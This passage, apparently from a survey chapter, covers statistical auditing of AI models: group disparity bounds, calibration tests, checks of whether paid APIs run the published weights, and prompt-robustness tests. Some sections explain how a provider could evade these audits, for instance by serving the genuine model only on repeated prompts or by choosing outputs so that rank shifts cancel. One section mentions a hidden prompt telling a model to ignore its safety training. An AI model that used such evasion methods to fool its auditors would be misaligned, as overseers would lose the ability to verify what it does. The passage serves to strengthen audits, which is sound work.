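Rescaling makes the margin wider for the very largest groups and much narrower for the rest. Below the minimum size, the margin again varies with the inverse square of the group's size, so a group with 0.5% of the inputs gets a margin four times as wide as a group with 1%. The auditor can still ask about the smaller group but will learn very little.

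The probability that all the limits hold tends to exactly 95% if the scores are bounded and the collection of groups has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, as intervals, rectangles and half-spaces do. The guarantee holds simultaneously over groups but only pointwise over distributions, so these limits are still unreliable for rare behaviours. For a short list of groups with 0-or-1 scores and a fixed target, exact binomial limits with a Bonferroni correction are again safer. If one of 50 groups has 40 inputs and no failures, its upper limit for the failure rate is about 16%, compared with 7% if it were the only group.

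Cherian and Candès also give a faster procedure for an auditor who only needs to know whether each disparity exceeds a tolerance $\tau$. It uses the statistic

$$\hat w(G)\big(\hat\epsilon(G)-\tau\big)=\frac1m\sum_{i\in G}(Y_i-\theta-\tau).$$

This is a sum over the group's inputs, so for collections such as all intervals, a computer can find the maximum without checking every group. The drawback is that the threshold, $\tau+t^*/\hat w(G)$, is stricter for small groups.

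### How well the bounds work

Cherian and Candès apply the bounds to *conformal prediction*, a technique that outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one in, for example, 90% of cases. The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so the success rate could be much lower for some of them. They simulated 4,000 points with one input variable between 0 and 5 and audited all 1,275 intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 80.2% on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. These bounds are below 90% partly because of their margins, so they do not show that the success rate on any interval is as low as its bound.

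They also checked the method on simulated data with known errors, using 200 trials per setting and a nominal coverage of 90%. In the table, power is the share of intervals that the auditor could certify among those whose true error was below the threshold.

| Inputs | Coverage, weighted | Coverage, rescaled | Power, weighted | Power, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 15% |
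| 400 | 86% | 84.5% | 15% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 90.5% | 88% | 38% | 74% |

Rescaling roughly doubled the power at 1,600 inputs and nearly tripled it at 400. Cherian and Candès describe the gap between nominal and actual coverage as minimal even in small samples, which seems too optimistic. With 200 inputs, at least one rescaled limit was wrong in 19% of trials instead of the nominal 10%, a difference of about four standard errors. The faster yes-or-no procedure had a similar problem when every interval was exactly at the threshold, issuing a false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 inputs and 9.5% with 1,600.

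### Flagging groups in COMPAS

COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Cherian and Candès audited it with records of 6,781 people that the news organisation ProPublica obtained in 2016, and they counted a score of 5 or more as high risk. They compared false-positive rates, meaning the share rated high risk among people who did not reoffend within two years, across groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age. The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another. The audit flagged a group if its rate was significantly more than 5 percentage points above the average, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

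Flagging tests each group separately instead of using a supremum. The bootstrap estimates a standard error for each group, each group gets its own p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses these p-values to decide which groups to flag.

ProPublica had already found a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The audit traced this disparity to younger Black defendants, and it also flagged nearly every group of people under 25. An audit by race alone would not have shown that the problem affects young defendants generally.

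The result depends on which error the auditor measures. The company behind COMPAS prefers to measure the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. Among the 2,525 Black and white defendants with that rating, Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. On this measure, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as at least 5 points below average. The two sets of results are compatible because they have different denominators, and a certificate for one measure guarantees nothing about the other.

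The proof for flags assumes that the auditor knows the target in advance and that either the groups are disjoint or the scores are 0 or 1. The COMPAS audit estimated its target, the average rate, from the same data, so the proof does not quite cover it. In 1,000 simulated audits of models that predict income from US census data, the false discovery rate stayed well below 10% at every sample size from 100 to 3,200, even in tasks that broke the assumptions. Few groups in those audits had a disparity exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely, so the simulations were a fairly easy test.

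### Hidden errors in a model's confidence

Groups are harder to list when the inputs and outputs are free text. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing them in its audit of *confidence scores*, which estimate how likely each of a language model's answers is to be correct.

They give the example of a model whose answers all have a confidence of 0.8. Overall, 80% of the answers are correct, so the confidence looks perfectly calibrated. But the other 20% are all time conversions that confuse minutes with hours. Let the *residual* $r$ be 1 minus the confidence for a correct answer and 0 minus the confidence for a wrong one. The mean residual is zero overall and $-0.8$ for the time conversions, which is a group disparity with $r$ as the score and a target of zero. Rescaling the confidence cannot fix this, because correct and wrong answers would all get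 the same new confidence.

To search for such errors, the auditor chooses a *kernel* $k(z,z')$, a function that is large when two answers have similar features $z$ and $z'$. The kernel defines a collection of weighting functions $f$, which act like groups with soft edges. The test uses the identity

$$\Big(\sup_{\|f\|\le1}\big|\mathbb E[r f(Z)]\big|\Big)^2=\mathbb E[r\,r'\,k(Z,Z')],$$

where $r'$ and $Z'$ come from an independent second prompt. The left side is a squared supremum over infinitely many functions. The right side is an average over pairs of answers, so the auditor can calculate a supremum by taking a sum.

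With the simplest kernel, which is 1 for answers in the same group and 0 otherwise, both sides equal

$$\sum_g \big(w_g\,\epsilon_g\big)^2,$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share and $\epsilon_g$ its mean residual. In the example, the correct answers contribute $(0.8\times0.2)^2$ and the time conversions $(0.2\times0.8)^2$, for a total of about 0.05. A kernel that compares only the confidence scores gives zero and misses the error. The weighting by group size also means that small groups count for very little. If the time conversions made up 1% of answers instead of 20%, with the same mean residual, they would contribute only 0.00006.

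Dey and colleagues treat prompts, not answers, as the sampling units. Answers to the same prompt often share a mistake, so the test averages their contributions within each prompt and multiplies only across different prompts. Including pairs from the same prompt would bias the statistic, and this bias shrinks no faster than the statistic's random variation. The test could therefore reject a correct score too often, even with more prompts. The cut-off comes from a multiplier bootstrap with one multiplier per prompt, and the guarantee is pointwise and asymptotic.

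In simulations where two groups' errors cancelled at each confidence level, the test with group features detected the errors and a test based only on the score did not. With correct scores and a nominal level of 5%, the false-positive rate was between 4.85% and 5.90% in seven settings. In an eighth, which used a learned auditor, it was 6.3% (126 rejections in 2,000 trials). If all eight true rates were 5%, at least one observed rate would be this far off by chance about one time in 15. A follow-up with 18,000 trials did not explain the excess.

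Failing to reject does not certify the score. Dey and colleagues provide an upper bound that can certify it, but the bound is loose. With 1,000 prompts and a kernel that never exceeds 1, the 95% upper bound on the supremum is about 0.11 even if the observed value is zero. With the same-group kernel, a group that makes up 20% of answers could still have a mean residual of 0.54.

### Comparing an input with its neighbours

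Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, also avoid listing groups. They ask whether the content of a text helps to predict its score after accounting for recorded characteristics such as length. If $X$ is a numerical representation of the content and $Z$ the recorded characteristics, the hypothesis is

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X,Z]=\mathbb E[Y\mid Z].$$

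If it is true, no group of similar texts scores higher or lower than its recorded characteristics predict. The test has four steps:

1. Split the data in half, and use the first half to learn to predict $Y$ from $Z$.
2. In the second half, calculate each residual $r_i$, the actual score minus the predicted one.
3. Link each text to the few texts with the most similar content.
4. Calculate
$$T=\frac{\sum_{\text{links}}r_ir_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{\text{links}}r_i^2r_j^2}}$$
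and reject the hypothesis if $|T|>1.96$.

If the hypothesis is true and the predictions are accurate, each product $r_ir_j$ has a mean of about zero. Products that share a text are uncorrelated, so their variances add, which gives the denominator. If a cluster of similar texts scores higher than predicted, linked residuals tend to have the same sign, which makes $T$ large. $T$ is a sum over links and needs no supremum or bootstrap. A second version swaps the two halves and combines the results, so every text contributes to the test.

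In simulations, the version that swaps the halves had false-positive rates between 4.4% and 7.8% at a nominal 5%. Some of these rates are slightly high, but one competing method reached 95.6%. Liu and colleagues then applied the test to three collections of feedback on language-model data.

| Data | Score | Adjustments | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 assistant replies written by people | Human quality rating | Length, number of ratings | 0.002 |
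| 1,000 model solutions to mathematics problems | Whether a person found an error | Length, number of steps, subject, difficulty and data-collection round | 0.068 |
| 3,000 pairs of model answers | Preference of a Mistral 7B judge | Length, models that wrote the answers | 0.0008 |

The low p-value for the Mistral judge shows only that length and model identity do not fully explain its preferences. It does not show that the judge is unfair, since good and bad answers ought to differ in content. The test does not identify which content matters or how much.

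It can also miss some patterns. For example, if long answers on a topic score better than predicted and short ones score worse, neighbouring residuals have opposite signs and their products cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest linking texts that are similar in both content and recorded characteristics, but they have not worked out how to balance the two.

A sum over links, like the earlier sum of squares, has little power to detect problems in small groups. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on most of 1,000 inputs but only 30% accurate on ten that are similar to each other. Even if all ten are linked to each other, those 45 links are among at least 3,000 and move $T$ by no more than about 1.3. If the ten inputs were one of 50 groups on a list, an exact binomial test with a Bonferroni correction would detect the problem about 65% of the time.

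### Groups found in the same data

Auditors often find groups by looking at the failures. Suppose 10,000 inputs fall into 200 groups of 50, and the true failure rate is 10% in every group. There is an 85% chance that at least one group has an observed failure rate of 22% or more. If the auditor tests only that group, as though they had chosen it in advance, the p-value is below 1%.

One solution is to use limits that hold simultaneously for every group the search could have returned. Cherian and Candès's limits do this, so the auditor can pick the worst of the 1,275 intervals and its limit is still valid. The collection of groups must be fixed and not too rich. This approach does not work if the auditor reads failed transcripts and notices that many of them mention dates, because nobody can list all the patterns the auditor might have noticed.

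The alternative is to split the data. Cherian and Candès suggest fitting a decision tree to one half and using its final branches as the groups to test in the other half. Halving the data makes the standard errors about 40% larger, but there are fewer groups to correct for. With eight groups, the one-sided Bonferroni cut-off is 2.50 standard errors, or 3.53 standard errors in the full data, which is still lower than the 3.95 needed to test all 1,275 intervals. All the outputs for one prompt, and any close rewordings of it, have to stay in the same half, since otherwise the two halves would not be independent.

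If a group makes up 1% of 1,000 inputs, splitting the inputs in half leaves about five members of the group in each half, which may be too few to find the group or to test it.

The result can also depend on how the data are randomly split. Liu and colleagues repeated each of their analyses with 200 random splits. On the mathematics solutions, 117 of the splits gave a p-value below 0.05, so an auditor who split the data only once would probably have reported a significant result. Their combined p-value of 0.068 is twice the median over all the splits. Doubling the median keeps the false-positive rate at or below the nominal level if the individual p-values are valid, even though the splits overlap.

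### Groups nobody listed

A certificate for the listed groups may not cover their intersections. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women. If the model fails on 20% of inputs from young men, 20% from older women and none from the other two groups, the failure rate is 10% for each sex and each age group, so an audit that checks sex and age separately finds no disparity.

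A limit on a listed group's failure rate also gives a weak limit for any smaller group inside it. If the group's failure rate is at most $b$, the rate in a subgroup that makes up a share $u$ of the group is at most $b/u$. With a limit of 2% on the group, the rate in a tenth of it could be as high as 20%.

Cherian and Candès can go further by replacing groups with smooth, non-negative weights $h(x)$ and bounding

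$$\epsilon(h)=\frac{\mathbb E[(Y-\theta)\,h(X)]}{\mathbb E[h(X)]}$$

for infinitely many weights at once. As in Dey and colleagues' test, a kernel defines the collection, and the maximum in each bootstrap draw reduces to the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. In the conformal example, they chose a union of three separate intervals that was not on the original list and approximated it with a smooth weight. With 1,000 points, they could state with 90% confidence that the weighted success rate was at least 84.0%. That limit applies to the weighted population, which only resembles the three intervals. The margin also grows with the inverse square of the average weight, as in the first version of the bootstrap, and the rescaled version takes too long to compute. Narrow groups therefore still get no useful limit.

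All of these methods depend on the features the auditor records. If a model fails on requests from speakers of one dialect, and neither the metadata nor the representation of the text reflects the dialect, no kernel, graph or decision tree can separate those requests from the others. The only bound on the failure rate for that dialect is then the one implied by the overall failure rate.

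## Testing whether two models or prompts produce the same behaviour

A group audit examines one model, but auditors also compare two systems, such as a model before and after retraining, a published model and a paid service whose provider claims to run it, or a prompt and a reworded copy. Whether two systems "behave the same" depends on what the auditor compares.

### Three null hypotheses

A *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test tries to reject. Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the distributions of the two systems' outputs on input $i$. Then "the same behaviour" could mean any of the following:

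1. **Equal averages:** the mean score over all inputs is the same.
2. **Equal pooled scores:** if the auditor combines the scores from all inputs, the two systems' scores have the same distribution.
3. **Equal outputs on every input:** $P_i=Q_i$ for every $i$.

The third hypothesis implies the second, and the second implies the first, but neither implication works in reverse. Suppose a judge grades answers from 0 to 1 on a set of questions, half about law and half about medicine.

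| Model | Grade on every law question | Grade on every medical question | Average | Pooled grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | All 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Half 0, half 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Half 0, half 1 |

Models A and B have equal averages but different pooled grades. B and C have the same pooled grades, although their grades differ on every question.

When scores are 0 or 1, the average determines the pooled distribution, so the first two hypotheses are equivalent. The earlier retraining example, in which refusals rose on half the inputs and fell on the other half, satisfies both and violates the third. The third hypothesis also covers differences that the score does not record. For example, if two models refuse every request, but one writes its refusals in English and the other in French, they have the same refusal rate on every input but different outputs.

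An auditor who cares about expected total harm should test the first hypothesis, even though the third is stricter. Rejecting the third shows only that some difference exists, and that difference may be harmless.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To test the third hypothesis, the auditor needs a way to measure the distance between two distributions of text. One approach is to pick a function $f$ that turns an output into a number, such as its length, and compare the average of $f$ under the two distributions. Any single function will miss some differences. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) therefore uses the largest difference over a whole collection of functions:

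$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|\le1}\big(\mathbb E f(Y)-\mathbb E f(Z)\big),\qquad Y\sim P,\ Z\sim Q.$$

As in Dey and colleagues' audit of confidence scores, a kernel $k$ defines the collection. Each output $y$ has a vector of features $\phi(y)$, and $k(y,y')$ is the inner product of two such vectors. Each function has the form $f(y)=w\cdot\phi(y)$, where the weight vector $w$ has length at most 1. The difference in averages is then the inner product of $w$ with the difference between the two mean feature vectors. It is largest when $w$ points in the same direction as that difference, and the function with this $w$ is the *witness function*. The supremum is the length of the difference, and expanding its square gives

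$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(Y,Y')+\mathbb E\,k(Z,Z')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(Y,Z),$$

where $Y'$ and $Z'$ are second, independent outputs. The distance is large if outputs from the same system resemble each other more than outputs from different systems do. For example, let $k$ be 1 if two outputs are both refusals or both not, and 0 otherwise. If the refusal rates are $p$ and $q$, then $\mathrm{MMD}^2=2(p-q)^2$.

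With finite samples, the estimated distance is rarely zero, even for identical systems. A *permutation test* estimates how large it would be by chance. The auditor randomly shuffles the outputs between the two systems within each input, recalculates the distance, and repeats this $B$ times. If $b$ of the recalculated distances are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$. Under the third hypothesis, the system labels are arbitrary, so the test is valid at every sample size if the outputs are independent.

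### Checking what a paid service runs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) uses this distance to check whether companies that sell access to open-weight models run the published weights. A company can cut costs by *quantising* a model (storing its weights at lower precision), and customers see only the outputs.

Their kernel compares prompts $x$ as well as outputs:

$$k\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\mathbf 1\{x=x'\}\,\tilde k(y,y').$$

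The factor $\mathbf 1\{x=x'\}$ sets the similarity between outputs on different prompts to zero. If all prompts are equally likely, the overall $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is proportional to the average of the $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ values for each prompt. None of these values can be negative, so a change on one prompt cannot cancel a change on another. Without the factor, the test would compare pooled outputs and could miss changes that cancel across prompts.

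Gao and colleagues recommend setting $\tilde k$ to the number of positions at which two outputs have the same token (a word or part of a word). This kernel therefore compares the two systems' token probabilities one position at a time. Suppose one model writes "AA" or "BB" with equal probability, and the other writes "AB" or "BA" with equal probability. In both models, A and B are equally likely at each position, so the distance is zero even though the models never write the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can be zero for different distributions. With a kernel that checks whether whole outputs match exactly, the distance is zero only when the distributions are the same, but long outputs almost never repeat exactly, so this kernel has little power in small samples.

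They tested the method on 25 short Wikipedia extracts at a time, which five models had to continue for 50 tokens. They compared each model with quantised and watermarked copies of itself. With an average of 10 outputs per prompt from both the original and the copy, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. Power was much lower against copies stored at 16-bit precision. The test also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts.

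Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's version of one model) from nine companies in summer 2024. They considered both the full-precision and 16-bit weights acceptable, so an endpoint had to differ from both to fail. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged the endpoint if at least half the repeats showed a statistically significant difference. After correcting for testing on up to three sets of prompts, they flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

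Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 11 failures. At a 1% false-positive rate, a faithful endpoint would fail five or more of ten independent repeats about once in 40 million audits. The 20 passes are weaker evidence. Companies often return text rather than tokens, so this audit compared characters, which is harder. In a simulation with characters and a 5% false-positive rate, the power for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% against a watermarked copy and only 7% against an 8-bit copy. The company Together disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

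A flagged endpoint does not necessarily give worse answers. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variance in their accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart because they gave different wrong answers.

The method also fixes the number of samples in advance, so an auditor who rechecks an endpoint every week needs a time-uniform guarantee.

### One output per prompt

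A company that wants to cheat could notice when someone sends the same prompt ten times and answer with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The auditor needs a local copy of the genuine model, so the method works only for models with public weights. It has four steps:

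1. For each of $m$ prompts, get one output from the service and $R$ outputs from the local copy.
2. Give each output a score $s$ that measures how surprising its tokens are to the genuine model. For each token, take its place in the model's ordering of possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and average the logarithms of these places.
3. Calculate the share $r_i$ of the $R$ local scores that are below the service's score, and break ties at random.
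4. Test whether the values $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the genuine model, its output is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so $r_i$ is very nearly uniform whatever the prompt. The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic

$$\omega^2=m\int_0^1\big(\hat H(u)-u\big)^2\,du,$$

where $\hat H(u)$ is the share of the $r_i$ that are at most $u$. This is an average squared gap between two curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap instead.

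Zhu and colleagues simulated companies that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper substitute. They calculated power for every fraction from 0 to 1 and reported the area under that curve. A test that always rejects scores 1, and one that rejects 5% of the time regardless of the data scores 0.05. The table gives the areas for quantised substitutes.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD | KS on pooled scores |
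|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The rank test was best at detecting all three 4-bit models, but no test could reliably detect the 8-bit ones. The rank test was also best at detecting a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training, with areas between 0.86 and 0.90. Every test used 100 calls to the service, which the rank test spread over 100 prompts and MMD over ten. The rank test also used 10,000 outputs from the local copy. The comparison is fair if only calls to the service cost money, but it does not show that ranks measure distance better than kernels.

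The KS test in the last column compares the pooled scores, so it tests the second hypothesis. When Zhu and colleagues compared a model with itself on a different graphics chip, this test rejected in at most 0.4% of trials instead of 5%. This is probably because its cut-off allows for a random mix of prompts, but both samples contained the same prompts in the same proportions. The pooled interval for a fixed set of inputs is too wide for the same reason.

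In the same comparison between chips, MMD rejected in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%. Small numerical differences between the chips might account for some of the excess rejections.

Zhu and colleagues also tested four live endpoints. Both methods flagged two Llama endpoints in at least 94% of trials. MMD flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service had left out the space at the start of each output, which moved every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%. A test that compares characters can therefore flag a difference in formatting alone.

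### When shifts in rank cancel

The rank test compares each output with others on the same prompt, but then pools the ranks. It can therefore miss opposite changes, as the following derivation from the test's definition shows. Suppose that on half the prompts $r_i$ has density $2u$, so high ranks are more likely, and on the other half it has density $2(1-u)$. The pooled density is

$$\tfrac12\cdot2u+\tfrac12\cdot2(1-u)=1,$$

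which is exactly uniform. The average rank is 2/3 on the first half and 1/3 on the second, but these shifts disappear in the pooled ranks. A company could produce this pattern by drawing two outputs from the genuine model for every request, then returning the more surprising one on half the prompts and the less surprising one on the rest.

If the auditor draws the prompts at random from a population with equal shares of the two kinds, the test rejects 5% of the time, the same rate as when the service is faithful. If the sample contains exactly half of each kind, the test rejects even less often, and the expected value of $\omega^2$ is 2/15, compared with 1/6 when the service is faithful. Adding prompts does not improve detection in either case.

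This example does not contradict the paper's theory. Zhu and colleagues require that, on any fixed prompt, the score's distribution differs whenever the output distributions differ, and the example satisfies that condition. But their calculation of how many prompts the test needs makes the stronger assumption that all the ranks come from one common distribution, which the example violates. Their condition on the score therefore guarantees that the ranks deviate from uniform on each affected prompt, but not that the pooled ranks do.

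The problem may be uncommon in practice. If quantisation makes outputs less likely under the genuine model on most prompts, the shifts go in the same direction and add up. Fine-tuning seems more likely to cause shifts in opposite directions, because it could make a model more predictable on some topics and less so on others. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method against a company that knows how it works.

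A second output per prompt fixes the problem. Let $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$ be the ranks of two outputs on the same prompt, each compared with its own set of local outputs. The auditor can average the products

$$(r_{i1}-\tfrac12)(r_{i2}-\tfrac12),$$

which have mean zero if the service is faithful. In the example the mean is $1/36$ on both halves, since the product of two negative shifts is positive. With 100 prompts this is 3.3 standard errors above zero. The cost is that the service sees each prompt twice. Alternatively, the auditor can sort the prompts by topic in advance and test each topic separately, which needs only one output per prompt but works only if the shifts follow the topics.

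### One input and several changes to it

Some tests concern a single input, such as whether a medical answer changes when the prompt begins "Act as a comedian". In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) draw $n$ outputs from the original prompt and $n$ from the changed one. They embed each output and compute two sets of similarities, one between pairs of original outputs and the other between original outputs and outputs from the changed prompt. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, a measure of distance that is zero when they have the same distribution.

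The similarities are not independent, because each output appears in many pairs. Rauba and colleagues therefore shuffle the outputs and recalculate all the similarities, which gives a valid p-value if the outputs are independent. When testing several changes to the prompt, they recommend a Bonferroni correction. The correction reduces power, but more outputs can restore it. Testing eight changes instead of one takes about 63% more outputs per prompt for 80% power, according to their normal approximation.

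Eight personas were tested on nine models with a healthcare question. Four were medical, such as a doctor, and should not have changed the answer much. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical persona had a significant effect, while the four other personas had significant effects in five of eight tests across the two models. Most of the smaller models did not follow this pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B did.

In the table of results, 18 of the 72 effects are significant at the 5% level for a single test. A Bonferroni correction over the eight personas for each model lowers the p-value threshold to 0.6%. Seven of the 18 effects fail to meet this threshold and two clearly meet it. The other nine have p-values between 0.1% and 1%, and the published significance levels do not show which of them are below 0.6%.

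The statistic also has a blind spot, because it never compares the changed outputs with each other. Suppose two outputs have similarity 1 if both are refusals or neither is, and 0 otherwise. If the refusal rate is $p$ for the original prompt and $q$ for the changed one, the difference between the average similarities in the two collections is

$$(p-q)(2p-1).$$

When $p=1/2$, this is zero for every $q$. If a change to the prompt raises the refusal rate from 50% to 100%, the two collections of similarities still have the same distribution, so extra samples do not make the test reliable. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ also includes the similarities between changed outputs, and equals $2(p-q)^2=0.5$ here. Real similarities take many values, so the cancellation will rarely be exact, but an auditor can easily avoid it by using MMD.

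### Harmless rewordings

With enough samples, these tests will detect differences of no practical importance. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (*Testing for LLM response differences*, 2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It said yes 87.0% of the time when the prompt spelled his name "RA Fisher" and 94.8% with "R.A. Fisher". A caption gives a slightly different ending for the second question, so the dots may not be the only change. About 200 samples per wording are enough to detect a gap of this size with 80% power.

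Their solution is a *composite* null hypothesis, which allows for a whole set of rates. The auditor lists rewordings that should not matter, samples $K$ of them, and estimates the rate $\hat p_j$ for each. If $\hat p'$ is the estimated rate for the new prompt, the test rejects when

$$\min_{1\le j\le K}|\hat p_j-\hat p'|>\varepsilon.$$

The new prompt therefore has to differ from every sampled rewording. The test no longer rejected often when only the dots changed, but it could still detect the change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and it detected the change to "eugenicist" more easily.

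The method needs a lot of data. To guarantee a low false-positive rate, the number of samples per rewording has to grow faster than $K^2$. In one example, the procedure called for 26 rewordings with 192,307 samples each. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most about 12%, slightly above the target of 10%, though the bound is loose. The full experiment used over 20 million outputs and cost about \$200 for one yes-or-no question. The theory also assumes that the rates of the rewordings are spread evenly over an interval, which they were not here.

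*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to studies that change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and treat any change in the output as an effect of that detail. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% for paraphrasing one sentence.

They therefore test whether a targeted edit changes the output more than a paraphrase does. The paraphrase should alter about the same share of tokens, since larger edits have larger effects. On one of their triage questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

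Yang and colleagues re-examined a study of 100 patient descriptions with three triage questions, four kinds of edit and two Llama models. Using five measures of change, they ran 120 tests, and only five showed a significant difference from the paraphrase baseline. All five involved the smaller model and the edit that added expressive language.

They also ran a test that allows only for random variation between outputs. They used ten outputs per prompt, measured the divergence between the original and edited answers on each case, and averaged over the cases. They calculated p-values by shuffling within each case. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 were significant, but 12 of those were not significant on any measure against the paraphrase baseline.

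The baseline may not explain all 12. As Yang and colleagues point out, the two tests use different statistics, and it is harder to show that one change exceeds another than that a change exists. With only 100 cases, the paraphrase test could also miss moderate effects. But when the paraphrases missed their target edit length, they altered too few tokens, so an unfairly strong baseline is not the reason.

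Comparison with a paraphrase baseline tests something narrower than the original studies did, namely whether a targeted edit, such as changing a patient's stated gender, affects answers more than rewording does. If a model is very sensitive to wording, the edit needs a larger effect to stand out, so an erratic model can pass more easily than a stable one. A patient whose diagnosis changes with the stated gender has reason to object even if a paraphrase would have changed it as often, so the auditor should also report the raw rate of changed answers.

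The direction of the changes can distinguish bias from sensitivity to wording, because a bias pushes answers the same way, while paraphrases probably push them in different directions. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly significant effect, although gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. In another data set, about decisions such as loan approvals, none of 14 demographic changes had a significant effect compared with the baseline. But those tests measured only the size of the changes. For the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.0, so a test of direction might have found a significant effect.

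### Combining inputs before or after measuring the change

Averaging signed changes over inputs works well for detecting a bias with a known direction, but opposite changes cancel, as in the retraining example. Averaging the size of the change on each input avoids this, but needs at least two outputs per input from each system. It also counts noise as change, so the cut-off has to come from a permutation test or something similar. In Yang and colleagues' test of sampling noise, a gender swap caused almost the same average divergence in both Llama models on one question, but the effect was significant only for the larger model, whose answers varied less from run to run.

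A third option is to test each input separately and take the largest deviation, which suits a few large changes better than many small ones. The obvious method, a permutation test for each input with a Bonferroni correction, often has too few samples to work. With five outputs per system, the most extreme result for a yes-or-no behaviour is five occurrences from one system and none from the other, which has a p-value of $2/\binom{10}{5}$, or 0.8%. After a Bonferroni correction for seven or more inputs, even this result is not significant at the 5% level, so the test cannot detect a change of any size.

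The auditor can do better by shuffling the two systems' outputs within every input at once and recording the largest difference each time. Suppose 999 of 1,000 inputs never show the behaviour under either system, and on the last input it appears in all five outputs from one system and none of the five from the other. Shuffling cannot create a difference on the 999 inputs, so the p-value for the maximum is still 0.8%, and it already accounts for all 1,000 inputs. If the behaviour occurs about half the time on many inputs, large differences will often arise by chance, and the auditor needs more outputs per input.

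An intermediate approach is to group similar prompts and test each group. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe how two systems differ on some of the prompts in each group. A second model then scores outputs from the remaining prompts against that description, without being told which system wrote them. A rank test compares the scores, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5%. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, an average of 108 of 135 groups had a confirmed difference. For a narrower edit to a model's factual knowledge, the average was 41. The method gives auditors a readable description of each confirmed difference, which a distance does not. But the test pools the scores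 within each group, so opposite changes on prompts in the same group can still cancel.

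## Audits that choose inputs or stopping times as they go

The comparison tests in the previous section are valid only if the auditor fixes the number of outputs in advance and tests once. Many auditors instead check a service every week, stop when the results look clear, or follow up a failure by trying similar inputs. An ordinary test then gives too many false alarms, but other methods allow for these practices.

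### Repeated looks at the same test

Suppose an auditor compares two equally good models and tests for a difference at the 5% level after every batch of inputs, using all the data so far. If the auditor stops at the first significant result, a false alarm at any look counts. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the resulting false-positive rates for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data:

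| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The false-alarm rate rises slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it never stops rising. The z-scores after 1,000 inputs and after 100,000 have a correlation of only 0.1, so the later test carries a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm. An auditor who never stops testing gets an unlimited number of such chances.

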